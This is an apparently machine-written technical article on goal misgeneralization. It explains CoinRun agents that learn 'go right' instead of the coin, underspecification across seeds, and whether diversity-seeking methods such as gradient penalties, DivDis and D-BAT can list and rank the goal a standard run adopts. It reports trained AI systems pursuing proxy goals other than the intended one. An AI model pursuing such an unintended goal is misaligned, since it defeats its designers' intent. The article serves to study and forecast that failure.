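# Whether hypotheses from diversity-seeking training predict the goal a standard training run adopts

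## Why several goals can fit the same training data

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although both goals fit its training. It can happen because training data rarely determine what a system should do in every situation. Several rules may fit the same examples, or earn the same reward, and differ only on inputs that were not in training. An ordinary training run produces a system that follows one of these rules, but the training score does not show which one.

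Since the early 2020s, some machine-learning researchers have deliberately searched for alternative rules or goals that fit the same training data. Diversity-seeking training does this by fitting several models to the data while penalizing similarity between them. It produces a list of candidates that all fit the training data but differ from one another on new inputs. The researchers mostly wanted image classifiers that work more reliably when conditions change. A developer could also try to use such a list to predict, before deployment, which goal an ordinarily trained system has learned. Whether that works depends on how the list relates to what ordinary training learns.

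### The coin at the end of the level

The usual example is CoinRun, a simple platform video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A level ends when the agent hits an obstacle, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. Only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent has a practically unlimited supply to practise on and cannot rely on a memorized sequence of moves.

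Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agents could still get through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the far end. They behaved as if their goal were "go right", although the designers had rewarded them for getting the coin. A goal like "go right", which earns the same training reward as the intended goal but leads to different behavior in other situations, is a proxy goal.

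The training reward could not separate the two goals. Let R give a reward of 1 for taking the coin and R′ give a reward of 1 for reaching the right end. As long as the coin lies at the right end, every playthrough gets the same reward under R and R′. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) therefore has the same expected return under both, and the learning algorithm computes the same updates. If the designers had used R′ instead of R, the same run would have produced a network with identical weights. Training on more levels of the same sort or reaching a higher score would not have separated the goals.

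Two goals can both fit the training data even if some levels distinguish them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Suppose a share α of the training levels distinguishes the goals, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α in average return. If training only gets within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, that policy is an acceptable end point for training. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but they deliberately leave open whether training will find one. Results from CoinRun suggest that the existence of such a policy doesn't determine whether training finds it, since Langosco and colleagues got much better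 behaviour once just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

### Defining the failure

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact formal definition. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the training environments, $\mathcal{E}'$ for the new ones, π for the agent's policy and $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximizes R. The agent misgeneralizes if there is a reward function R′ such that

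$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

In words, the agent acts like an R′-maximizer in both sets of environments, and like an R-maximizer only in the first.

Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy, because it asks only that some R′ exist, and for almost any policy one can write a reward function that rewards exactly what the policy does. An agent that ran in circles after the coin moved would qualify, with running in circles as its "goal". Langosco and colleagues guard against this by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new environment, one in which it is optimizing some reward function and one in which it is following a fixed program with no aim. They count a case as goal misgeneralization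 only if the first explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable and the intended reward is low. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable outside small environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the fair criticism that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. On their account the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, while its actual behaviour fits some other goal. Nothing in this requires an internal representation of a goal, let alone a desire. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which they prompted with ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model was supposed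 to ask the user for their values. Given "6 + 2", with nothing unknown, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The dialogues had fitted "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well. (Gopher picked this up from a prompt and not from a change to its weights, so the case bears only loosely on training runs.)

Speaking of one R and one R′ is also a simplification. Even "go right" was ambiguous in CoinRun, because the training levels end in a wall and the agent might have learned to seek the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "go right". But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so the critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned different proxies in the same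 training run.

Candidate goals sometimes form a continuous range rather than a set of separate items. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so any goal between "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields" did well. In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, the agent's behaviour fell somewhere in the middle of that range, so a list of only the two extremes would have described it badly.

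### A training run as a draw from a distribution

The general name for this is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases in which the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions carry real information about the diagnosis, so the best predictor on such data has to use them, and one would expect every run to show the same defect. With underspecification, two runs that differ only in an arbitrary choice can score the same and then behave quite differently in use.

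Something must still decide which predictor comes out. Part of it is inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture, its pretraining and its optimizer to prefer some fitting solutions over others. The rest is chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. If a standard training run is one ordinary optimization of the training objective, with no term that rewards diversity, then the natural thing to forecast is a distribution:

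$$p(h \mid D, A) = \Pr_{s}\big[\,A(D,s)\ \text{behaves like}\ h\ \text{on the separating inputs}\,\big].$$

D is the training data, A is the whole training procedure apart from the seed s, and h is a hypothesis, meaning one candidate rule or goal. The separating inputs are those on which the candidates give different answers. The definition includes them because two networks never have the same weights, so we need a standard for when they count as having learned the same thing. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a strict standard, under which two functions are equivalent if they agree on every item of a chosen unlabelled dataset. Whether two candidates count as different therefore depends on the dataset. Without the permeable wall, for example, "go right" and "go to the wall" would have been one hypothesis.

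The adopted hypothesis is the one a particular run learns, and how much it varies between runs has to be measured. It seems to vary little in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a simple maze game, changing only the seed could change which of two objects a trained agent went for.

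Small language models can differ even more sharply from seed to seed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers (the network type behind current language models) to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a cruder one, which moves the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the crude rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Across 50 seeds, every model was perfect on sentences like those in training. On sentences that distinguish the rules, the runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0%, and with a suitably mixed training set, both outcomes occurred among the seeds. In other runs, accuracy on these sentences kept swinging throughout training, so the hypothesis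 such a run adopts depends largely on when training stops.

Chance seems to affect how a model generalizes even when training starts from fixed pretrained weights. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), five runs started from identical weights of CLIP, a pretrained image model, and differed only in how the training examples were divided into batches. In the two set-ups that generalized best, one or two of the five runs did substantially worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images. Five runs are very few, but they are enough to show that data order alone can affect generalization.

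The outcome of training can be predictable even when many hypotheses fit the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) measures underspecification as the share of a model class, by volume, taken up by models that fit the data but disagree elsewhere. The paper treats this share as a sign of how far arbitrary and random factors determine the result. But the share counts models regardless of how often training reaches them, and a strong inductive bias can make even a badly underspecified problem quite predictable. In CoinRun, at least three goals fit the training levels, yet the agents moved right with one seed after another.

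### Coverage, ranking and calibration

Asking whether a candidate list "predicts" the adopted goal runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Coverage is whether the adopted hypothesis is on the list at all. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how it can fail. The researchers trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fitted two rules: the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses, or it nests properly. On strings that separate the rules, most models clustered around one rule or the other, but a third, small cluster used only the first symbol. That rule mislabels half of the negative training examples, so a list of simple rules that fit the data would have excluded it. These models used it only on the unfamiliar strings. They all had one layer and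 were trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which also shows that the distribution depends on A and not just on the data.

Ranking concerns whether a signal available in advance can identify which hypothesis on the list a run will adopt. The obvious signals are the order in which the search found the hypotheses, their simplicity, and how closely they fit the training data. Calibration concerns whether forecast probabilities match how often runs adopt each hypothesis.

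A list of possible goals can be ranked correctly and still lead to a badly calibrated forecast. Suppose that 100 CoinRun training runs produced 70 agents that go right, 25 that go to the wall and stop there, and 5 that seek the coin. A list containing only "coin" and "right" covers 75 of the runs. Ranking "right" first identifies the adopted goal in 70 runs, which is the best possible result without using the seed. But predicting "right" with 95% confidence would be badly calibrated, because only 70% of the runs adopt that goal. A calibrated forecast from the same list would have to leave 25% for goals that are not on it.

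Calibration takes the most compute to check of the three, since it requires many runs of the same procedure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train over 1,000 agents because they had reduced each run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. They consider the same exercise infeasible for frontier models.

### The intended goal and the adopted one

Most of the published evidence on diversity-seeking training concerns whether the search finds the rule the designer intends, not whether it finds the rule a standard training run adopts. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write h* for the intended labelling rule and h_ERM for the one ordinary training finds. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, or minimizing the average error on the training data.) To evaluate a list of candidates, they assume an oracle that picks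 the one with the best test accuracy, and they report that accuracy as the measure of whether the search found h*. Lee and colleagues do much the same with real labels. Their running example is a dataset with cows on grass and camels on sand, where a classifier can go by the animal or by the background. They train several classifiers that disagree on new images, ask for the true labels of the few images on which they disagree most, and keep the classifier that gets the most right.

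This test is sensible for someone who wants a good cow detector, but a forecaster needs to know whether the list includes the rule that standard training adopts. Suppose that standard training on the cows and camels adopts the background rule. A list with the animal rule and a rule about image brightness would pass in either study, even though it misses what standard training learned. A list with the background rule and the brightness rule would fail, even though it includes the rule a developer needed to be warned about. Teney and colleagues present it as a strength of their method that it finds predictive features standard training ignores, so success by that measure is no evidence that the list includes the rule standard training adopts.

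Many benchmarks hardly show the difference between finding the intended rule and finding the rule that standard training adopts. If the experimenters have planted two cues in the data, a pair of disagreeing models that includes the intended rule may well include the unintended one too, because little else in the data fits the labels. Teney and colleagues suggest, from their experiments on real image datasets, that natural data contain far more than two predictive features. A short list of hypotheses can then include the intended rule but leave out the adopted one.

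## How diversity-seeking methods find candidates, and what their order means

Which rules a search puts on its list depends on how it measures similarity between models. The three methods described here date from 2021 and 2022, and their developers tested them on classifiers, mostly of images. All three minimize a sum of two parts. In the notation of Benoit and colleagues, slightly simplified, the sum for K models is

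$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(h_i)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}A(h_i,h_j).$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss of each model. A is large when two models are similar, and the factor in front of it turns the sum over pairs into a weighted average. The weight α sets how much similarity matters relative to fit. With α = 0, similarity isn't penalized, and the models differ only by chance. With a very large α, a model can lower the total by getting training examples wrong if this makes it different enough from the others. So the objective alone doesn't guarantee that every candidate on the list fits the training data.

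### Comparing input gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients. A model's input gradient gives the rate at which its output changes with each part of the input, so it indicates which parts the model relies on. For two models the similarity at a training example x is the dot product

$$\delta_{12}(x)=\nabla g_1(x)\cdot\nabla g_2(x),$$

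where g is the score a model gives to its top class. Training starts several small classifiers from different random weights, usually on top of a shared network that turns each image into a list of features. At each step it computes every classifier's ordinary loss and its gradients at the training examples, adds up the dot products over all pairs, and updates all the classifiers together. The method needs no data beyond the training set.

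A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, colour and shape, which are always equal in the training data. If two models both compute 2 × colour, their gradients are both (2, 0) and the dot product is 4. If the second model switches to 2 × shape, its gradient becomes (0, 2) and the dot product falls to 0. The switch doesn't change the training loss, because the two scores are identical on every training example. Near a training point, a model's output is roughly its value at that point plus the gradient times the distance moved. Models that fit the data have the same values at the training points, so different gradients make their predictions diverge as inputs become less familiar.

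The weakness is that two models can have unrelated gradients and still use the same information. If colour is visible all over an image, one model can read it from the left half and the other from the right. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) used the gradient penalty to train pairs of classifiers on images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The pairs did not capture both digits well, and the researchers suspect a similar cause. Lee and colleagues had similar trouble with photographs of birds in which the species always matched the background. In the worst-classified group of images, a pair trained with the penalty reached 33.4% accuracy, and a pair trained without it reached 34.8%. Developers of rival methods ran both tests and used only two classifiers, whereas Teney and colleagues trained up to 96, so the tests are weak evidence about larger collections.

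### Comparing answers on unlabelled data

The other two methods compare models' answers on a second dataset, which needs no labels. This dataset should contain separating inputs, such as cows on sand in the cow and camel example.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every training step takes a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones. The labelled batch gives each head's ordinary loss. The unlabelled batch gives the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

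$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and each head chooses each class half the time. If the heads always agree, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each with probability 0.5, and the sum is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If they always disagree, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur, and the sum is again ln 2, because each head's answer still determines the other's. If the answers are independent, all four pairs have probability 0.25 and the sum is 0.

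A head could bring the first penalty to 0 more easily by answering 1 to every unlabelled input, since a constant answer gives no information about the other heads' answers. DivDis therefore adds a second penalty for heads whose mix of labels on the unlabelled data differs from an expected mix, usually that of the training set. If the expected mix is even, this penalty is 0 for a head that splits its answers evenly and ln 2 for a head that always answers 1.

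D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, starts by training one model in the ordinary way. It then freezes that model and trains a second one on the same labelled data, with an extra loss on each unlabelled input:

$$A(h_1,h_2)=-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. When both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the loss is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, they disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.20. Each later model gets the same penalty, averaged over all the models before it. With more than two classes, the method groups them into the predicted class and all the rest.

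DivDis and D-BAT therefore use different definitions of "diverse". The table shows how each penalty changes with the two models' agreement on the unlabelled data. The mutual information figures are for models that give definite answers with balanced labels, and the D-BAT losses are for models that are always 90% confident.

| Agreement on unlabelled inputs | Mutual information | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|
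| 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The D-BAT loss keeps falling until the models disagree about everything, while mutual information is lowest when they agree half the time. Both groups cite the bottom row to defend their choice. Lee and colleagues argue that a classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same input features, so a penalty should treat them as alike. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that two useful rules can also be exact opposites on a particular unlabelled dataset, and then mutual information wrongly treats them as identical.

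Both arguments are correct, but for different data. If every unlabelled image shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal rule and the background rule disagree on all of them, and only D-BAT's measure tells the rules apart. If the animals and backgrounds are mixed evenly, the two rules agree on half the images and are statistically independent, which DivDis rewards. Pagliardini and colleagues tested their objection on unlabelled points drawn only from cases where the rules conflict, which favours their measure.

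### Training together or one after another

D-BAT trains its models one after another, but Pagliardini and colleagues first derived a version that trains two at the same time, which they found unstable. In their two-dimensional test problem, sequential training gave two simple rules, including the ordinary solution. Simultaneous training gave two rules with more complicated boundaries, and neither was the ordinary solution. They advise against simultaneous training for this reason, since nobody knows in advance which features are misleading and the simplest rule may be the right one. Forecasters have a stronger reason for caution, because the ordinary solution is what they are trying to predict.

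Sequential training takes more compute because every extra D-BAT model requires another full training run, and Benoit and colleagues considered a list of 64 infeasible. A DivDis step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one, mostly because the network must also process the unlabelled batch. Extra heads add little compute. But the heads share one body, so they can use only the features it keeps. Pagliardini and colleagues make this objection to the shared network in the gradient method, since no classifier on top can recover a feature that the network has discarded.

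### How the unlabelled data determine the second rule

Benoit and colleagues worked out what each penalty finds in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Inputs are points in a square, and the training data fill only the upper left corner, labelled 0, and the lower right corner, labelled 1. The intended rule is "the right half is class 1", but an unintended rule, "the lower half is class 1", fits the training data equally well. Each model is a straight boundary through the centre, so a single angle describes it. The model follows the unintended rule at 0°, where the boundary is horizontal, and the intended rule at 90°, where it is vertical. Every angle in between also fits the training data. At 180° the boundary is horizontal again, but the labels are swapped, so the upper half is class 1.

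The calculation varies the spurious ratio of the unlabelled data, which is the share of inputs on which the unintended rule gives the same answer as the intended one. At a ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points are in the upper right and lower left of the square, where the two rules conflict. At a ratio of 0.5, they are spread evenly over the square. The calculation assumes that the first model has learned the unintended rule, at 0°, and determines where the second model ends up. To compare only the penalties, Benoit and colleagues built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another.

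With a ratio of 0, D-BAT's second model should disagree with the first on every unlabelled point. The vertical boundary does this and also fits the training data, so D-BAT finds the intended rule. DivDis-Seq needs a model that agrees with the first on exactly half the points. That is the diagonal at 45°, which cuts both unlabelled corners in two. With a ratio of 0.5 the vertical boundary already agrees with the first model on half the points, so now DivDis-Seq finds the intended rule. Between these cases, its angle for a spurious ratio r is

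$$\beta(r)=90^\circ-\arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r}.$$

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | Second model, D-BAT (in theory) | Second model, DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90°, the intended rule | 45°, the diagonal |
| 0.25 | 180°, the first rule reversed | 56° |
| 0.5 | 180°, the first rule reversed | 90°, the intended rule |

The 180° entries look wrong because reversing a rule that fits every training example makes it misclassify all of them. This conflict remains in the proof, which assumes that models give each class a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the second model agrees with the first on even one unlabelled point, the probability of disagreement there is 0 and the D-BAT loss is infinite. No finite training loss can outweigh that, so the reversed rule has the lowest total loss whatever the value of α. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that this solution violates the training objective.

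The argument also needs the training loss to stay finite. With the usual cross-entropy loss and the same all-or-nothing probabilities, a single misclassified training example would also make the loss infinite, and the two totals could not be compared. For less extreme probabilities, Benoit and colleagues add the condition that α must be large enough. As a rough calculation, if both models are 90% confident and the spurious ratio is 0.5, the intended rule has a loss of 0.11 per training example and 0.96 per unlabelled point, while the reversed rule has losses of 2.30 and 0.20. The reversed rule then has the lower total once α exceeds about 2.9. Benoit and colleagues set α to 5 for D-BAT in their main image experiments, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues used values from one millionth to 1. The choice of α can therefore determine whether D-BAT's second model fits the training data, and so whether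 it is a candidate at all.

In theory, D-BAT's boundary jumps to 180° as soon as the ratio rises above 0, because some unlabelled points then lie arbitrarily close to the horizontal line in the corners that the training data occupy. A real dataset has finitely many points, and Benoit and colleagues found that the boundary turned gradually in their experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the straight boundaries with a small neural network. At ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified training data, while the DivDis-Seq network did not.

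The example also depends on an assumption about which rule the first model learns. Lee and colleagues used nearly the same problem and describe the diagonal as the simplest solution, the one existing methods learn. In a three-dimensional version, their independently trained models relied on a roughly equal mix of all three inputs. If D-BAT's first model were the diagonal, the horizontal and vertical boundaries would tie for second place when the spurious ratio is 0. Each disagrees with the diagonal on half the unlabelled points, and no other boundary that fits the training data disagrees on more. Whether the second model learned the intended rule or the unintended one would then depend on chance or the optimizer.

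The methods also depend on the unlabelled data when they are applied to images. Benoit and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles so that in training every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. The vehicle was the intended cue. They varied the proportion of unlabelled images that kept this pairing, and measured the accuracy of the best model each method found on images where digit and vehicle were unrelated. D-BAT did best at a proportion of 0 and both versions of DivDis at 0.5, as in the square example. At other proportions, a method's accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points, and neither tuning α for each proportion nor training more models made up the loss. As the proportion approached 1, both methods fell to chance, which is unavoidable because the unlabelled data then no longer distinguish the digit rule from the vehicle rule.

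The effect was much smaller on a more realistic task, classifying hair colour in photographs of faces when gender matched hair colour throughout the training data. Moving from a ratio of 0 to 0.5 lowered D-BAT's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised DivDis-Seq's from 84.8% to 86.1%. At a ratio of 1, D-BAT scored 74.6% and DivDis-Seq scored 73.2%. The direction matches the theory, but a difference of one or two points would hardly affect the choice of method. For forecasting, the result matters mainly because it shows that the same training data can produce different lists of candidates.

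A poorly chosen unlabelled dataset can add a candidate that nobody would otherwise consider. If the unlabelled images look different from the training images, the second model can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then use the first model's rule on anything that resembles the training data and give the opposite of the first model's answer on everything else. Such a model fits the training data perfectly and gets the best possible D-BAT score without learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found that larger networks, which can learn such shortcuts more easily, needed a smaller α.

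### Does an early place on the list predict adoption?

D-BAT's objective contains no term for simplicity, so any preference for simple rules has to come from the network and its optimizer. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the method as looking for a good rule among the few simplest ones, but this is an intuition about the method. If the search works outward from simple rules to complex ones, and ordinary training favours simple rules, then the rules D-BAT finds early should also be the ones that ordinary runs adopt most often. "Early" here refers to the order of models on a list, which is separate from the order in which a single run picks up features.

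D-BAT's first model comes from a standard training run by definition, so its place at the top of the list means only that one ordinary run produced it. How well it predicts another run's goal depends on how much runs vary. In the invented CoinRun numbers from the previous section, 70% of agents go right, 25% go to the wall and 5% seek the coin. The chance that a second run adopts the same goal as the first is then 0.7² + 0.25² + 0.05², or about 56%. Always predicting "right" would be correct 70% of the time, but finding out that "right" is the most common goal takes several ordinary runs, with no diversity penalty needed.

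The later places in the order depend on the unlabelled data, which ordinary training never uses. D-BAT's second model is, as far as the optimizer can manage, the rule that fits the training data and disagrees most with the first model on the unlabelled data. Suppose ordinary runs adopt rule A most often, rule B sometimes and rule C rarely. On one unlabelled dataset, B disagrees with A on 20% of the inputs and C disagrees with A on 60%. If all models are 90% confident, the D-BAT loss is 1.41 for B and 0.80 for C, so C comes second. On another dataset these percentages could be reversed, and B would come second. Standard training uses neither dataset, so the frequencies with which runs adopt A, B and C stay the same, and at least one of the two orders must be wrong about them.

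The penalty could even push likely alternatives to the adopted goal down the list. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same behaviour in nearly every level. If a training run adopts one of them, a run with a different seed could plausibly adopt the other. A search that rewards disagreement is unlikely to list both unless the unlabelled data include many levels that separate them, such as levels with a permeable wall. Changing the architecture can also alter the order, because it can change the first model and therefore every later one.

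The order of DivDis's heads has no meaning. DivDis trains all heads together, and swapping two of them leaves the total loss unchanged, so the random starting weights determine which one is head 1. In Lee and colleagues' learning curves for the two-dimensional problem, both heads first learn similar functions and later split into different rules, so the heads do not appear one by one during training either. The gradient method also trains its models in parallel, and their numbering is just as arbitrary.

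When a search trains many models, the number that learn each rule is another possible signal of which rule a standard run will adopt. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Teney and colleagues with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and an animal or vehicle. Each picture alone was enough to predict the training label. They trained five sets of 32 ordinary networks, and all 160 networks relied only on the handwritten digit. Sets of 32 networks trained with the gradient penalty included some that used each picture, but more relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two.

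The digit is thus among the most common choices in the diverse collections, and every ordinary network adopts it. But the shares would poorly predict how often ordinary networks make each choice. The penalty is designed to make the networks differ, so some of them always use pictures that no ordinary network used, and the digit's share is well below the 100% seen in ordinary training.

What the same experiment shows depends heavily on the definition of "found early". A rule could also count as found early if even a small collection includes it. To measure this, the table gives the best network's accuracy gain over the 50% expected from guessing for each picture, as a percentage of the gain the architecture achieves when only that picture predicts the label. The percentages are calculated from the published accuracies.

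| Picture | Accuracy when it alone predicts the label | Gain reached with 8 networks | Gain reached with 96 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95% | 92% |
| House number | 89.7% | 81% | 87% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 35% | 79% |
| Animal or vehicle | 68.7% | 31% | 63% |

This measure ranks the house number second and the clothing third, even though more networks relied on the clothing. Ordinary training adopted the digit in every run, so it can test only which candidate should come first, not whether the house number or the clothing should come second.

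A proper test would compare discovery rank with adoption frequency over many seeds, on a task where ordinary runs differ. The grammar task of Qin and colleagues varies in this way, since some seeds learned the correct rule and others the crude one, but ranking more than two rules would require a richer task. The experimenters would train perhaps 100 standard runs and sort them by their behaviour on inputs where the rules disagree, with a category for runs that match no listed rule. With 100 runs, the measured frequency of a rule that 5% of runs adopt would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. They would then repeat the diversity search with many seeds and several unlabelled datasets, and record where each rule first appears. They would have to exclude the first D-BAT model because it is an ordinary run, and including it would make the ranking look more predictive than it is.

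The search should also have to outperform the alternative that needs the least computing, which is repeating the standard training run. A D-BAT list of five models takes at least as much computing as five standard runs. With the CoinRun numbers above, five standard runs would miss the wall-seeking goal about 24% of the time and the coin-seeking goal about 77% of the time. A ranking would be most useful for goals that rare, because a handful of standard runs gives almost no evidence about which is more likely.

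## Whether the candidates include what standard training learns

A ranking of candidates can only help a forecast if the adopted hypothesis, or something close to it, is on the list. To test this, an experimenter would run the diversity search and then train several ordinary models with seeds that the search did not use. Each ordinary model m gets a coverage score, its highest agreement with any candidate on the separating inputs:

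$$c(m)=\max_{h\in C}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[m(x)=h(x)\big].$$

C is the list of candidates, U is the set of separating inputs, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two models give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For agents, x could be a level and the answer could be the object the agent goes to. The scores should be listed run by run, because an average of 90% could mean that every run agrees with some candidate on 90% of the inputs, or that four runs in five match a candidate perfectly and the fifth does no better than chance.

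The score needs a chance baseline, because picking the best match from a long list favours lucky matches. If there are two classes and every answer is a coin flip, the best of 64 candidates matches about 76% of the answers on average with 20 separating inputs, and about 54% with 1,000. For a real list, an experimenter can estimate the baseline by shuffling the ordinary model's answers among the inputs and recomputing the score. The score also has a practical upper limit, because ordinary runs don't always agree with each other. If they agree on 90% of the inputs, a candidate that agrees with them on 90% matches them as well as another ordinary run would.

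Scoring only the separating inputs can fail to reveal that no candidate matches the ordinary model. Suppose the list contains the animal rule and the background rule for cows and camels, but the ordinary model classifies by brightness. Given an unusually dark photograph of a cow on grass, both candidates answer "cow" and the ordinary model might answer "camel". The photograph doesn't count toward the score because the candidates agree on it. The experimenter should therefore also report how often the ordinary model agrees with the candidates on the other new inputs.

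### What the training procedures guarantee

D-BAT guarantees some coverage because its first model comes from an ordinary training run. That model would score 100% against the list of candidates because it is one of them, so the test needs separately trained models. A run with another seed may learn something else. In the grammar task, for example, if D-BAT's first model learned the crude rule, the list would cover a run that learned the correct rule only if one of D-BAT's later models also learned it.

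The argument Pagliardini and colleagues use to motivate D-BAT also gives a limited guarantee for other seeds. Suppose the second model disagrees with the first as much as any model that fits the training data can. If the two disagree on only 10% of the unlabelled inputs, every ordinary run that fits the data must agree with the first model on at least 90% of those inputs.

This result would be useful to a forecaster, but it holds only if the optimizer found the most different model. It is also uninformative when the disagreement is large. In the square example from the previous section, with a spurious ratio of 0, the vertical boundary disagrees with the horizontal one on every unlabelled point, so another run could differ from the first by any amount.

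DivDis trains all its heads together and doesn't reserve one for the ordinary solution. Lee and colleagues point out that only one head can represent the simplest solution, so the others have to find something else, but there is no guarantee that any head will represent it. In the square example with evenly spread unlabelled data, Benoit and colleagues found that two jointly trained heads learned the horizontal and vertical boundaries. This list includes what ordinary training learns if that is the horizontal boundary, as Benoit and colleagues assume for the sequential methods, but not if it is the diagonal, as Lee and colleagues report. The two heads disagree in two corners of the square, and the diagonal cuts each of those corners in half, so it agrees with each head on exactly 50% of the separating inputs. That is the lowest possible score for a list of two, because with two classes the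 two candidates give opposite answers on every separating input.

More heads solve the problem in this case. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the same task and found that together they spanned the boundaries that fit the data, including the diagonal. If 20 heads were evenly spaced between 0° and 90°, the nearest would be about 2.4° from the diagonal and would classify 96% of the separating inputs the same way. Twenty heads can cover the whole range closely because a single angle describes every candidate here, whereas a neural network that classifies photographs can vary in far more ways.

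The three-dimensional version of the task comes closer to a direct comparison between candidates and ordinary models. Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each model's answers correlated with each of the three inputs. The DivDis heads depended on different inputs, while the independently trained models relied on all three about equally. They concluded that an ordinary ensemble does not cover the functions that fit the data. A forecaster needs to know the reverse, whether the diverse list covers what ordinary training learns, and the list seems to fall short there too. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, all three have the same sign in training, each head goes by the sign of one input, and the ordinary model goes by the sign of their sum. The ordinary model would then agree with each head on only 61% of the inputs where the heads disagree. The list would include a head for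 every input the ordinary model uses, but no head that combines them as the model does.

Teney and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in choosing the number of models for the gradient method. With too few, one model may rely on several features at once, and with too many, several models may each learn a different part of one rule. They were looking for a robust rule, but if standard training adopts a hypothesis that combines cues, the method could split that hypothesis across models in the same way.

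### Why diversity alone is not enough

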